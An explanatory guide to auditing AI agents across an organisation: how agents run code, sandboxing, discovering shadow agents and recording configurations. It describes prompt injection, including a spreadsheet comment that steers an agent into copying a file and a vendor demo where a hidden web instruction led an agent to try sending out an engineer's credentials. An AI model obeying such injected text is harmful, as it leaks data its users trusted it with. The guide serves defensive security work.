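# Auditing AI agents across an organisation and sandboxing the code they run

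## How AI agents come to run code

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can also open files, query a database, send a message, and run a program the model has just written. Organisations run agents on laptops, in build pipelines, inside business software and on their own servers. Often nobody reads the generated code before it runs, and its content depends on whatever text the model has received. Security teams therefore need to audit agents, which means finding them and establishing what each can do. They also need to sandbox the agents' code, which means running it in an environment, the sandbox, that limits what the code can read, change, run or contact.

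### One request, step by step

Suppose a sales manager uploads a spreadsheet of orders and asks an assistant for a chart of monthly revenue. A controlling program, which researchers usually call the harness, receives the request. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. The harness combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the manager's request into one long text, and sends it to the model.

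The model's reply is also text: a request to use a Python tool, with fifteen lines of Python attached. Nothing has run yet when the controlling program extracts the code, checks it against any permission rules, perhaps asks the manager to approve it, and passes it to the tool. The tool starts a Python process, which opens the spreadsheet and fails because the model guessed a column name wrongly. The controlling program adds the error message to the conversation, the model writes a corrected version, and the tool runs it, producing an image file. The model's next reply contains a sentence for the manager and no tool request, so the loop ends.

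*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this exchange of code and output as the basis of "a surprising fraction" of the agents in real use. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent, implements it in roughly 100 lines with a single tool, the command shell. Its loop checks the limits on steps and cost, sends the messages to the model, runs each command in the reply, appends the output to the messages and starts again.

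What the Python process can do depends on where the tool starts it. The tool can start it directly on the host, which is the machine and its operating system, or in a sandbox that runs on the host. Programs request files, memory and network access through system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. When the Python process opens the spreadsheet, the kernel checks the permissions of the account that started the process. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or a model wrote the program. Without a sandbox, the code can generally read whatever the person who started the agent can read. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a sandbox supplies a separate file system, shell and language runtime, and limits the resources the code can use.

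### Other ways into the loop

The manager uploaded her figures, but in many firms they would be in a database that the agent reaches through an MCP server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. Some MCP servers run on a remote machine and answer over the network. Others are local programs that the controlling program starts, so connecting an agent to a new data source can mean running someone else's software on the same host. When the model picks one of the server's tools, the server carries out the request, often with its own credentials.

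A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task. The finance team might write one on the house style for charts and include a plotting script. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that skills help because they let the agent assemble its work from validated parts instead of improvising each step. This benefit depends on someone having validated the parts. Anyone who can write to the folder can change what the agent does, and the effects may extend beyond the folder. For example, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can install the MCP servers that a skill lists as requirements. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, writes and revises its own skills from tasks it has finished.

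A hook is a command that an agent product or development tool runs automatically at a set event, such as just before a tool call. The model does not choose it. Hooks are useful as controls. In Mistral Vibe, for example, a hook can refuse a tool call or rewrite its inputs. But hooks are also another way for code to start on the host, and anyone who can edit the hook file controls what they run.

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were the user's instruction. For example, a customer could type a sentence into the comments column of the order spreadsheet telling the assistant to copy another file into its output. If the model complies, its next program draws the chart and also opens that file. The program is valid Python and the manager did ask for a chart, so the request looks normal from outside. Spreadsheets are only one entry point, and *HarnessSecurity-Bench*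 (2026), a test of security mechanisms for coding agents, sorts the entry points into six groups: repository files, instructions and skills, tool interfaces, stored memory, external services, and the user's own input.

Several developers try to counter injection through the text that the model reads. Hermes scans project instruction files for known attack patterns and blocks the whole file on a match. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, wraps text from a repository in markers that label it untrusted. Mistral Vibe's prompt ranks sources of instruction in seven levels, with outside data at the bottom. Pi, a deliberately minimal agent, cannot protect against injection through project files, according to its documentation. These measures may well make a model less likely to comply with injected instructions, but none of them changes what the Python process can open. Prompt text can also describe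 a check that does not exist. Barbaste and colleagues found that in OpenCode, another open-source agent, the editing tool's description states that editing a file the agent has not read will cause an error, but the tool has no code to track which files have been read.

### Where the loop runs and where the code runs

The controlling program and the generated code can run in the same place. Aider, an early open-source coding agent, runs commands directly on the user's machine, where Aider itself also runs.

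OpenHands can separate an agent's controlling program from the environment where its actions run. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) describes a set-up in which the program stays on the host and sends each action to a small server that carries it out inside a container. (A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network that shares the host's kernel.) Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, also separates the two and connects them through a log of every model call, tool call and result. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that if both share one container, the generated code runs right beside the credentials, and the whole run ends if the container fails. Anthropic is describing its own product, but the point about credentials applies to other products too.

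An auditor therefore has to examine both the controlling program and the place where the code runs, since protecting one well does little to protect the other. The controlling program has access to the model service, the conversation and often passwords or tokens for other systems. The place where the code runs holds the generated code and the files it works on.

How an agent runs code can also depend on a setting. Hermes can run its commands locally, in a container, on another machine over a remote login, or with a cloud provider. In a container, it skips its checks for dangerous commands unless somebody has connected a folder on the host to that container. An auditor can therefore learn almost nothing about what protects a laptop just from knowing that Hermes is installed on it.

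### What eleven coding agents have built in

Barbaste and colleagues made the fullest comparison. They read the source code of eleven coding agents, about four million lines in total, mostly in versions from July 2026. The table gives their findings on isolation and on the three kinds of extension.

| Agent | Isolation for the code it runs | MCP servers | Skills | Hooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | Built in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
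| Gemini CLI (Google) | Built in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenHands | Built in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hermes (Nous Research) | Depends on where it runs commands; none locally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Optional | No | No | No |
| Mistral Vibe (Mistral AI) | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenCode | None; permission rules only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
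| OpenClaw | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pi | None; available as an add-on | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aider | None | No | No | No |

Five of the eleven products have no isolation of their own, and in three more it depends on a setting. A product's size does not indicate whether it has isolation. Hermes has about 640,000 lines of code but no operating-system-level isolation. Pi's developers defend leaving isolation out on the grounds that users would easily mistake a partial sandbox for a real security boundary. That is a fair argument against weak sandboxes, but it leaves whoever installs Pi to provide the isolation.

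The researchers read the programs but did not run them. For Claude Code, they relied on a source snapshot that circulated in March 2026, and the shipping product has changed since. They warn that such inventory facts go out of date within weeks. "Built in" in the table means that the product has the feature, but it may be switched off on a given laptop. An auditor therefore still needs to check each installation.

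### Why securing one framework is not enough

An agent framework is a software library or product on which developers build and run agents. Controls placed in a single framework are unlikely to cover every agent in a firm. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven coding agents in the table runs on a general-purpose agent library such as LangChain, so on this evidence a control inside LangChain would reach none of them. Every development team wrote its own loop, and Google's Gemini CLI uses neither of Google's own libraries. The search covered dependency lists and import statements, so it could have missed a library loaded indirectly. The finding also concerns only coding agents, and a firm may well have other agents that do use LangChain.

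Security settings for one product don't apply to others, so a rule that forbids a command in Codex has no effect in OpenCode. Codex reads its command rules from files written in Starlark, a small programming language. Gemini CLI uses policy files in another format, and OpenCode has its own list of permission patterns, which by default allows most actions inside the project folder.

Skills, however, can be shared between products. OpenCode deliberately searches the folder where Claude Code keeps its skills. A developer who installs a skill for Claude Code, with the optional sandbox switched on, also makes it available to OpenCode, which has no sandbox. Products can also run each other. OpenHands can use Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as its engine. Omnigent, a Databricks program that coordinates other companies' agents, runs Claude Code inside Omnigent's own sandbox but relies on Codex's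 built-in one. A list of approved product names would not show these combinations.

A sandbox around an agent's shell commands also doesn't automatically cover the agent's MCP servers. A local MCP server runs as a separate process, and a remote one runs on a machine that laptop settings don't control.

Staff can also build agents inside business software without anyone approving or recording them. A salesperson, for example, can assemble one in a browser by choosing records, actions and a trigger. The agent's loop then runs on the vendor's servers, with permissions set in the vendor's administration pages, so the security team may find nothing on the salesperson's laptop. The source-code study does not cover these agents, so its findings on isolation may not apply to them.

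### The example firm

The following firm and all details about it are invented. It has 600 staff and five workflows. A workflow is one or more deployed agents together with their inputs, tools, credentials and outputs.

| Workflow (invented) | Where the loop runs | Where generated code runs | What lies nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Coding agents on developers' laptops | The laptop | The laptop, with or without a sandbox | Source code, developers' login keys, the office network |
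| B. An agent that repairs failing tests in the build pipeline | A build server | The same build server | The repository, the pipeline's passwords and tokens |
| C. A hosted assistant that runs Python on customer files | The firm's application server | A separate sandbox | Files from many customers |
| D. Agents that staff built in a no-code tool and a sales system | The vendors' servers | The vendors' servers, where the product allows code | Customer records, outgoing email |
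| E. A self-hosted agent service on Kubernetes, the system that schedules containers across servers | A container | Other containers, sometimes on the same server | Internal services, neighbouring containers |

The chart request belongs to workflow C, where the firm's engineers chose the sandbox and can inspect it. They have much less control over workflow D, where they may have to rely on whatever the vendor documents. In workflow A, a developer is present and can refuse a command if the product prompts for approval. Workflow B starts whenever a test fails, at any hour, and its model reads the text of the failing test. An outsider who can propose a change to the code may therefore be able to put text into that model's input.

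For each workflow, the audit must establish what is running, what its code can reach, and what evidence there is that the limits hold.

The firm's record of what is running has to include the agent configuration as well as the name of the model. The configuration is the settings, instructions, tools, permissions and credentials that decide what an agent can do. Zhou and colleagues point out that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability come from the software around the model, with the model unchanged, so two agents on the same model can have very different powers. The engineers could probably write down most of the configuration for C from memory, but they would have to look it up for A and D.

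Auditors need to check the code's access separately for the place where it runs, the controlling program and each MCP server. In workflow E, for instance, a container that holds no customer files may still be able to contact an internal service that does.

As evidence that a sandbox works, the firm needs the record of a test, run on the configuration now in use, in which code inside the sandbox tried and failed to open a forbidden file or contact a forbidden address. A vendor's statement that its product includes a sandbox shows only that the feature exists, and a ticked box on a settings page shows only that somebody meant to use it.

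## Finding the agents in use

The example firm could list its five workflows because someone there knew about each one. Such a list will miss shadow agents, which are agents in use that the organisation has not approved or recorded. No single record shows every shadow agent, since one built in a browser may leave no trace on a laptop. The security team therefore has to combine records, most of which other departments hold. It can sensibly start with lists that an administrator can export the same day and finish by questioning staff, which is easier once it has a list to ask about.

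### Administration pages and sign-in records

Platforms where staff build agents, such as Salesforce Agentforce and Microsoft Copilot Studio, keep records of those agents. Okta, an identity software company, draws an inventory from these two platforms and Amazon's equivalents. Nudge Security (2026) advertises a product that also collects each agent's creator, permissions and connections. A team without such a product can ask each platform's administrator for read access, though that person may well work in sales or project management. The search will miss any platform the team doesn't know the firm uses.

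An organisation may have several agents in use. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* summarises data from Nudge Security's customers. Among customers with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. More than half had agents on two or more platforms, and the agents ran on 15 platforms in all.

For the self-hosted service in workflow E, the Kubernetes administration interface lists the running containers, but someone who knows the software still has to identify which ones contain agents.

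The next place to look is identity records, which show OAuth grants. A grant lets one service act in another, and an employee creates one by clicking "allow" when an AI tool asks to read their email or files. The data then passes directly between the two cloud services without crossing the office network, and the grant lasts until someone revokes it. According to Help Net Security, 74% of the organisations in Nudge's data had at least one such integration with Anthropic and 67% had one with OpenAI, mostly in Google Workspace. In 2025, attackers stole the tokens that customers had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems.

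Administrators of the identity provider and the email system can export sign-ins and grants. A grant shows that a tool is allowed to read a mailbox, but not whether an agent is using that permission or a person is just chatting with the tool. Many agents have no identity of their own and run on their creator's existing grant, an API key or a team's shared connection. Nothing new then appears in the identity provider, and the logs record their activity under the employee's name, not the agent's. The exports also miss personal accounts. Okta's browser plugin can detect grants that staff make outside the identity provider, but only in browsers that the firm manages.

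### Scanning laptops

An endpoint scan examines the laptop itself, and the device-management team has to run it. CrowdStrike, a security vendor, offers a sensor that lists running and dormant agents on Windows and macOS. Its product page describes discovery on Linux, Kubernetes and cloud servers as "coming soon", so the sensor would miss most of workflows B and E if the firm's servers run Linux.

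Commercial products are easy to find because they have names, installers and folders. A home-made agent can be a few dozen lines of Python with none of these. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) examined how well a scan can find both kinds on Windows. They built an open-source program, Agent Detector, and tested it themselves.

The researchers sort the traces an agent leaves into six layers:

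- software identity, such as the program's name, folder and publisher's signature
- running processes, including which process started which
- network connections
- installation records
- configuration, such as settings folders and lists of MCP servers
- history, meaning the records Windows keeps of programs that ran earlier

They also sort agents and related software into nine classes, which differ in the layers where they are usually visible.

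| Class | Examples | Layers that give the main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex, Aider | Identity, processes, network, configuration, history |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop, the ChatGPT application | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
| Editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
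| Agents inside ordinary editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Network, installation, configuration |
| Programs that run models locally | Ollama, LM Studio | All six |
| Agentic browsers and browser extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Agent frameworks | CrewAI, OpenAI Agents SDK | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model and runs commands | Processes, network |
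| Supporting software | MCP servers, gateways, automated browsers | Processes, configuration |

On the test workstation, Claude Code left traces in all six layers, while a short Python agent left only a network connection and a command shell it had started. Both of the Python agent's traces disappear when the script stops.

### Why behaviour alone cannot identify an agent

A scan that looks for what agents do, rather than what they are called, can also match a developer's ordinary tools. It can detect that an agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, but ordinary tools do both too. For example, `npm install` downloads packages over an encrypted connection and may run their installation scripts in a shell.

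Canale and Soulis use what they call behavioural twins to show why behaviour alone can't reliably identify an agent. They describe a running program p by a pair, x(p) = (β(p), ι(p)). Here β is behaviour, such as the pattern of processes and the timing of connections, and ι is identity, meaning any name or address that identifies the software or the remote service. In one example, an agent contacts a model service every five seconds and passes commands to a shell. Its twin is the same script with one address changed, so that it contacts a public index of Python packages instead. The two programs have the same β but different ι. A detector that uses only β must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or flags the harmless script.

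The argument is valid but narrow, because real agents could differ from real automation in ways that a more sensitive detector might measure, such as the rhythm in which a model's answer arrives. The researchers accept this and did not test such a detector.

Agent Detector therefore checks both what a process does and whether it involves a known AI tool or service. Its catalogue has 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services, and it reports a probable agent when a process is connected to one of those services and has started a shell. To identify the service, it compares the connection's address with the addresses that the provider reserves for its API, or with those in the Windows DNS cache, which briefly stores the site names Windows has looked up and their addresses. It also reads configuration and installation records, which remain when an agent is not running.

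### What the test bench showed

The researchers ran 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that are not agents by themselves, and 9 benign workloads on one Windows laptop. The synthetic agents contacted real services with invalid keys, so no model answered. The components were a process that loads a library for running models, an MCP server on its own, and a client without tools. The benign workloads were three behavioural twins, five common developer tasks, and a script that had inherited an AI-related setting. Each program ran for eight seconds before a 24-second observation period, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. The researchers ran everything five times with ordinary user rights and five times as administrator. They compared Agent Detector with three simpler rules and counted a detection if it occurred in most of the five runs.

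| Rule (ordinary user rights) | Agents found, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 | AI components found, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A script interpreter with an encrypted web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Any program with such a connection and a shell | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. On the same workstation, the broader rule also flagged the VS Code editor and the Windows desktop. The top row shows zero because that rule matches product names, which the synthetic agents didn't have, but it did find the real products on the machine.

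The researchers list several reasons why Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its accuracy. It found two of the twelve agents in only three runs out of five. The researchers had corrected the program after earlier versions failed on five of the episodes, so those episodes are no longer independent tests. With only twelve agents, the 95% confidence interval for the share found runs from 74% to 100%. When run as administrator, the program found 11 of the 12.

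In every episode, the scan ran within seconds of the agent's start, but in production Agent Detector runs once an hour. The results on timing are therefore more useful to an auditor. In a separate test, the researchers ran an agent that made a call every ten seconds and closed its connection five seconds later, and they scanned it 40 times at random intervals. Agent Detector reported the agent in 15 of those scans (38%, with a confidence interval from 23% to 54%).

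Suppose a developer uses a similar agent for 20 minutes a day. An hourly scan runs during those 20 minutes on about one day in three, and when it does, it detects the agent a little over one time in three, so the chance of detection is roughly 12% per day. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one detection over 20 working days is about 93%. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a month of scans is far more likely to detect the agent than a single scan.

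Repetition helps less with some providers. OpenAI, Mistral, Groq and OpenRouter (which resells many companies' models) sit behind content-delivery networks, so they share addresses with unrelated sites. Agent Detector could match a connection to one of these four only while the provider's domain name was in the DNS cache, and in the test no match lasted longer than 295 seconds. An agent that keeps one connection open all afternoon is therefore visible for the first few minutes but probably not afterwards. Anthropic publishes a dedicated address range, which removes the problem for agents that use its API directly.

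Three other test agents went undetected every time. One reached its model through an intermediary that was not in the catalogue. Another ran for five seconds and ended before the scan. The last ran inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine on the Windows laptop, so the host's lists of processes and connections did not include it.

The program correctly reported all nine tools that the researchers expected to find on the workstation, including leftovers from removed ones, and a typical scan took 154 milliseconds. However, the workstation was one author's own laptop, running a consumer edition of Windows. The bench shows which traces reveal which agents, but the example firm cannot use it to estimate what share of its shadow agents a scan would find.

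### Network logs, repositories, bills and staff

The network team can supply logs from the firm's web proxy, which show connections to model services from machines that no scan covers. A log entry does not identify the process behind a connection, so an approved assistant and an unapproved script look the same if they use the same provider. Laptops at home may bypass the proxy, and a model that runs locally produces no outside traffic. The proxy also depends on a catalogue of applications. Microsoft's discovery service for cloud applications lists more than 31,000, as Canale and Soulis note, but cannot report one that is missing from the list. Logs are probably most informative for servers. A build server has few legitimate reasons to contact a model service, so even one connection is worth investigating.

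Code repositories are the obvious place to look for workflow B because its agent starts from a file in the build pipeline. The heads of engineering can give the security team read access to all repositories, including old ones. The team can then search for model libraries, providers' addresses, instruction files for coding agents and lists of MCP servers. Some of these lists exist only inside project folders, which the tested version of Agent Detector did not search. The search misses uncommitted scripts, and a match shows only that the code exists. The agent may never have run or may have stopped years ago. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* describes a related problem, in which firms discontinued pilots without cleaning them up, although the agents had received credentials and production access.

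Bills from model providers can reveal short-lived agents that a scan might miss, because even an agent that runs for five seconds uses tokens that somebody pays for. Finance can supply the invoices and expense claims, and whoever owns each provider or cloud account can usually break the usage down by project or key. The team should look for intermediaries such as OpenRouter as well as the well-known model companies. Bills will not show local models, free services or accounts that staff pay for themselves. In a 2025 global study of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis cite, 70% of those who regularly used AI tools at work used free public ones and 42% used tools from their employer.

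Finally, the team can ask staff, with managers' help. Only people can explain what an agent is for and whether anyone still needs it. But in the same global study, 61% of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI and 44% had used it in ways that broke their employer's rules, so a general request to declare all agents will miss some. Some people will also not realise that an automation they built counts as an agent. It is better to show each person the agents found through the other sources and ask which are theirs. Nudge Security's product similarly prompts an agent's creator to confirm its purpose.

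### How many agents other firms have found

Published counts of agents differ enormously. The largest recent figure comes from CrowdStrike. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that one Fortune 500 customer switched on CrowdStrike's discovery feature in August 2026 and found 18,000 agents on its endpoints, after approving only 300. This customer is presumably not typical, as CrowdStrike used the figure in the keynote that launched the product. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 agents were shadow AI.

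The number also depends heavily on what counts as one agent. Microsoft's discovery service counts each combination of user, device and type of agent, so a developer with three products on two laptops could count as six agents. Techzine reported an earlier count in which CrowdStrike's sensors found about 1,800 different AI applications across nearly 160 million installations. The 18,000 agents may likewise be a modest number of products on thousands of laptops. Nudge's median of seven agents is compatible with that figure, because Nudge mostly counted agents on hosted platforms and CrowdStrike counted software on devices.

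Surveys measure what security staff believe or remember. ServiceNow, a business software company, surveyed 500 security leaders in India. ETV Bharat's *Majority Of Indian Firms Hit By AI Agent Incident* (2026) reports that 37% of organisations had discovered agents in production in the past year that security teams had never registered or known about, and that only 18% could see all their agents in one place. ServiceNow also sells products in this area, and the head of its AI platform security business co-wrote *Stop asking if you're secure. Start asking if you're in control* (de Bont and Grady, 2026).

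Other surveys give higher figures. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents, based on 418 responses in January 2026. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, surveyed 2,800 security executives and practitioners in ten countries and found that 99% of organisations had discovered "ungoverned AI" in the past year, though that term is broader than agents (Riley, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*). Only 9% of organisations could discover and classify such AI automatically.

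Unrecorded agents are probably common, but I would not use any of these percentages to predict how many a given firm has. The publishers profit from alarming figures, and respondents can report only the agents that someone has found, so a firm that never looked may appear to have none.

### Estimating what the search missed

The example firm can do better with its own records if it has two lists of the same thing. It can then use the method biologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

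For workflow A, suppose a scan finds 120 installations of coding agents on laptops. Sign-in records show 80 installations, of which the scan found 48, or 60%. (The numbers are invented.) If the scan also found 60% of all the installations in the firm, the total is 120 / 0.6 = 200. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which here gives 120 × 80 / 48 = 200.

| Invented figures for workflow A | In sign-in records | Not in sign-in records | Total |
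|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the scan | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| Not found by the scan | 32 | 48 (estimated) | 80 (estimated) |
| Total | 80 | 120 (estimated) | 200 (estimated) |

The team has seen 120 + 80 − 48 = 152 different installations, so it has probably missed about 48. This number matches the overlap only by coincidence. Allowing only for chance, a standard 95% interval for the total runs from roughly 170 to 230.

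The calculation assumes independence, meaning that being in one list makes an installation neither more nor less likely to be in the other. This is often false. A developer who uses an approved product every day on a managed laptop will probably appear in both lists, while someone who occasionally runs an agent through a personal account may appear in neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. In the extreme case, suppose another 50 installations run inside virtual machines with personal accounts, where neither source records them. None of the three counts changes, so the formula still gives 200 when the true total is 250.

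The estimate can also be too high. If the scan covers only Windows and most sign-ins come from Macs, the two lists will overlap less than independent ones would. Poor matching has the same effect. Scans tend to list computers and sign-in records tend to list email addresses, so the team may miss matches. If it misses eight, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 240. Both lists should therefore cover the same period and count the same unit, such as one product for one user on one laptop. Leftover folders from removed products should not count.

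The most likely error is that both sources miss the same hidden agents, so I would treat 200 as closer to a minimum than a best guess. The team could check this directly by picking 30 laptops at random, going through them by hand with their owners, and seeing what share of the agents on them was already among the 152. This check depends on the owners' cooperation, and it covers only workflow A, because a scan of laptops doesn't show how many agents are on a sales platform.

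### Blocking unapproved agents or informing their users

An inventory reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Canale and Soulis illustrate this with a simple model of how unapproved scripts, automations and agents accumulate. If X is their number this month, next month's number is (1 − δ + σφ)X + ρA. δ is the share that the firm retires or staff abandon each month, φ is the share that are agents, and σ is how many new items each agent creates a month. A is the number of people who make things with unapproved agents, and ρ is how many items each of them creates a month. When σφ is greater than δ, the total grows exponentially.

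In the researchers' example, agents add 10% a month and 5% disappears, so the total keeps growing. If removals rise to 15%, the total levels off at ten items per employee. These parameters are illustrative. Nobody appears to have measured σ, and real growth would run into limits that the model leaves out. The model still shows that a single clean-up would achieve little if agents kept creating new items.

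The firm can block agents that its security team has not approved. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian shuts such agents down, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026). The advantage of blocking is speed. Columbus describes a CrowdStrike demonstration in which an engineer's coding agent read a hidden instruction on a web page and tried to send out the engineer's cloud credentials, and the company's sensor stopped it. The vendor staged this example, but the threat is realistic, and a notice to the engineer would have come too late.

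Agent Detector opens a window that lists the agents it has found, marks which are unapproved, links to the firm's policy and requires the user to tick a box. The window returns at every scan while the agent remains, but the tool never blocks anything. Canale and Soulis argue that most people use these agents in good faith and may not know that a policy exists, and that blocking pushes staff towards personal devices, where the firm sees even less. Both claims are plausible, but the study did not test the notice on any employees, so it provides no evidence that the notice changes what people do. People could easily start dismissing an hourly window without reading it. The record of a click is also weak evidence, because any program running under the user's account could produce it.

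Errors matter more when a firm blocks agents than when it only sends notices, because a mistaken block stops someone's work. The behavioural rules in the test flagged `npm install`, so a firm that had blocked on those rules would have broken a routine task for many of its developers. A firm that does block should therefore first confirm which product is running, and not rely on behaviour alone.

For the example firm, I think the better default on laptops is to inform users and give them a quick way to request approval. Blocking makes sense where the agent can reach something the firm could not easily recover, such as production credentials or customer files. It also makes sense on the build server in workflow B, where nobody would be at the screen to read a notice.

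Either choice requires scanning, and scanning employees' laptops is a form of monitoring. Agent Detector records the names of tools but no prompts, file contents or passwords. Some vendors want to go further, and CrowdStrike's chief executive told Columbus that firms need "prompt visibility". Reading prompts may help a firm investigate an incident, but it isn't necessary for finding out which agents the firm has. Even a list of names can become intrusive, because hourly findings for each user show when that person works with an agent. The firm should therefore decide in advance how long to keep the findings and who may search them.

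European law sets further limits. Canale and Soulis explain that, under the General Data Protection Regulation, an employer would normally rely on its legitimate interest in security as its legal basis. Consent is a poor basis because employees can rarely refuse freely, and ticking the box in the notice is not consent. The employer must collect only the data it needs and inform staff when it collects it. It should also expect to carry out a formal impact assessment for an hourly scan of every laptop. French law requires the employer to tell employees about such a tool before it collects anything about them. French firms with at least 50 employees must also inform and consult the works council before introducing it.

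These duties affect the researchers' advice to run scans without pop-up notices at first, so that the firm can find false alarms before it interrupts anyone. The advice is sensible, but in France, at least, the firm must still tell its staff about the scans before the first one runs.

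## Recording each agent's configuration

A search for agents produces a list of products, users and machines, but an entry such as "Claude Code, build server" does not show whether the agent can change the source code or only read it. The security team therefore needs a record of each agent's configuration. The record should have the same fields for every platform, so that the team can compare agents from different vendors and notice when one changes.

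### One record for every platform

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Owner | The person who answers for the agent, and a deputy |
| Purpose | The task, in one sentence |
| Product and version | The exact release |
| Model | Provider, model and version |
| Instructions | Location and hash of each instruction file or prompt |
| Tools and MCP servers | Each tool, and the command or address of each server |
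| Skills | Name, source and hash, plus any tools the skill pre-approves |
| Hooks | The event, the command and the hash of the script it runs |
| Identity | The account under which the agent acts |
| Credential scopes | What each key or token permits, and where the firm keeps it |
| Data reached | The systems and the most sensitive data in them |
| Execution location | Where the controlling program runs, and where the generated code runs |
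| Sandbox settings | On or off, writable folders, network rules |
| Approval rules | What runs without asking, what needs a person, what the product refuses |
| Log location | Where the logs are and how long the firm keeps them |
| Review date | The last approval and the next one due |

(A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different hash.)

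One approved record can cover many installations. If 150 laptops should have the same settings, the team approves one record and checks each laptop against it.

The version matters because the same settings file can have different effects in different releases. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, versions of Claude Code before 2.1.283 could drop nearly all the centrally managed sandbox settings if one of them had an invalid value. Since 2.1.283, Claude Code has checked each value separately and usually replaces an unreadable on-off setting with the stricter option.

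Skills can change the approval rules. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) discusses an image-conversion skill from the documentation of GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent. The skill contains only one conversion script but can pre-approve all shell commands. MCP servers are harder to describe. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that a server declares the inputs and outputs of its tools but not the access it needs, so a server that offers file search might also run shell commands. Someone has to read the server's code or ask its supplier to find out.

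An empty field could mean there is nothing to record or that nobody looked, so the team should write "none", "not applicable" or "unknown". *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) allows "unknown" in its format because requiring every prompt and credential would fail in practice. In workflow D, for example, the sandbox settings may stay unknown because only the vendor can inspect them. An unknown credential scope is more serious because the team then cannot estimate how much damage the agent could do.

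### Declared, effective and observed configuration

The declared configuration is the one given in the settings files, in the vendor's console and by the owner. The effective configuration is what the product applies on a particular machine after combining those sources. The observed configuration is what logs and tests show the agent doing.

These can all differ on one laptop. Suppose the example firm's central settings forbid its coding agents to read `.env` files, which often hold passwords. On one developer's laptop, the product skips those settings because it finds a higher-ranked source, so the effective configuration contains no such rule. The log shows that the agent opened a `.env` file on Tuesday. An auditor who read only the central settings would record a protection that this laptop lacked.

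A log entry showing that an agent read a file proves that it had access, but a month without such an entry does not prove that it lacked access.

The product itself usually gives the best record of the effective configuration. In Claude Code, `/status` shows the central source in use and any that the program skipped, and `claude doctor` lists invalid entries that the program dropped. Codex prints a summary of its configuration at start-up.

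### Where the settings are

Both products read settings from several levels. The table combines the locations in the two companies' documentation.

| Level | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| User | `~/.claude/settings.json`; `~/.claude.json` for MCP servers | `~/.codex/config.toml` |
| Project | `.claude/settings.json`, `.claude/settings.local.json`, `.mcp.json`, `CLAUDE.md` | `.codex/` folders in the repository |
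| Machine, controlled by administrators | `managed-settings.json` in a system folder, or a device-management profile | `requirements.toml` and `managed_config.toml` in a system folder, or a device-management profile on a Mac |
| Vendor's console | The claude.ai administration console | The Codex page for managed configuration |

Project files come with the repository, so a developer who clones it can get new settings without editing anything. The exception in the table is `settings.local.json`, which holds one person's settings for a project and is normally kept out of the shared repository.

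The policy that applies to a session also depends on where the session runs. Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's cloud don't read the files or the device profile on the developer's laptop, so the firm has to set their policy in the console. Remote sessions of Cowork, the agent in Anthropic's desktop application, have no device policy to read and don't fetch Claude Code's settings from the console either. The firm therefore needs a separate effective record for each place where it uses the product.

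For workflow D, the team can ask each platform's administrator to export the settings or, if the platform has no export, copy them by hand and date the copy.

### How precedence changes the effective setting

When the same setting appears at several levels, Claude Code gives priority to managed settings, followed by command-line arguments, the local project file, the shared project file and the user's file. Anthropic explains that permission rules are an exception because Claude Code merges them across levels. A developer can therefore add commands to the allowed list even if the firm has deployed its own. To prevent this, an administrator has to turn on a separate setting, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`.

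The sources of managed settings have their own ranking, with the console first, then the device-management profile, then the file in the system folder. By default, Claude Code applies the highest-ranked source that contains at least one policy setting and ignores the others, except for a few settings that it reads from every source.

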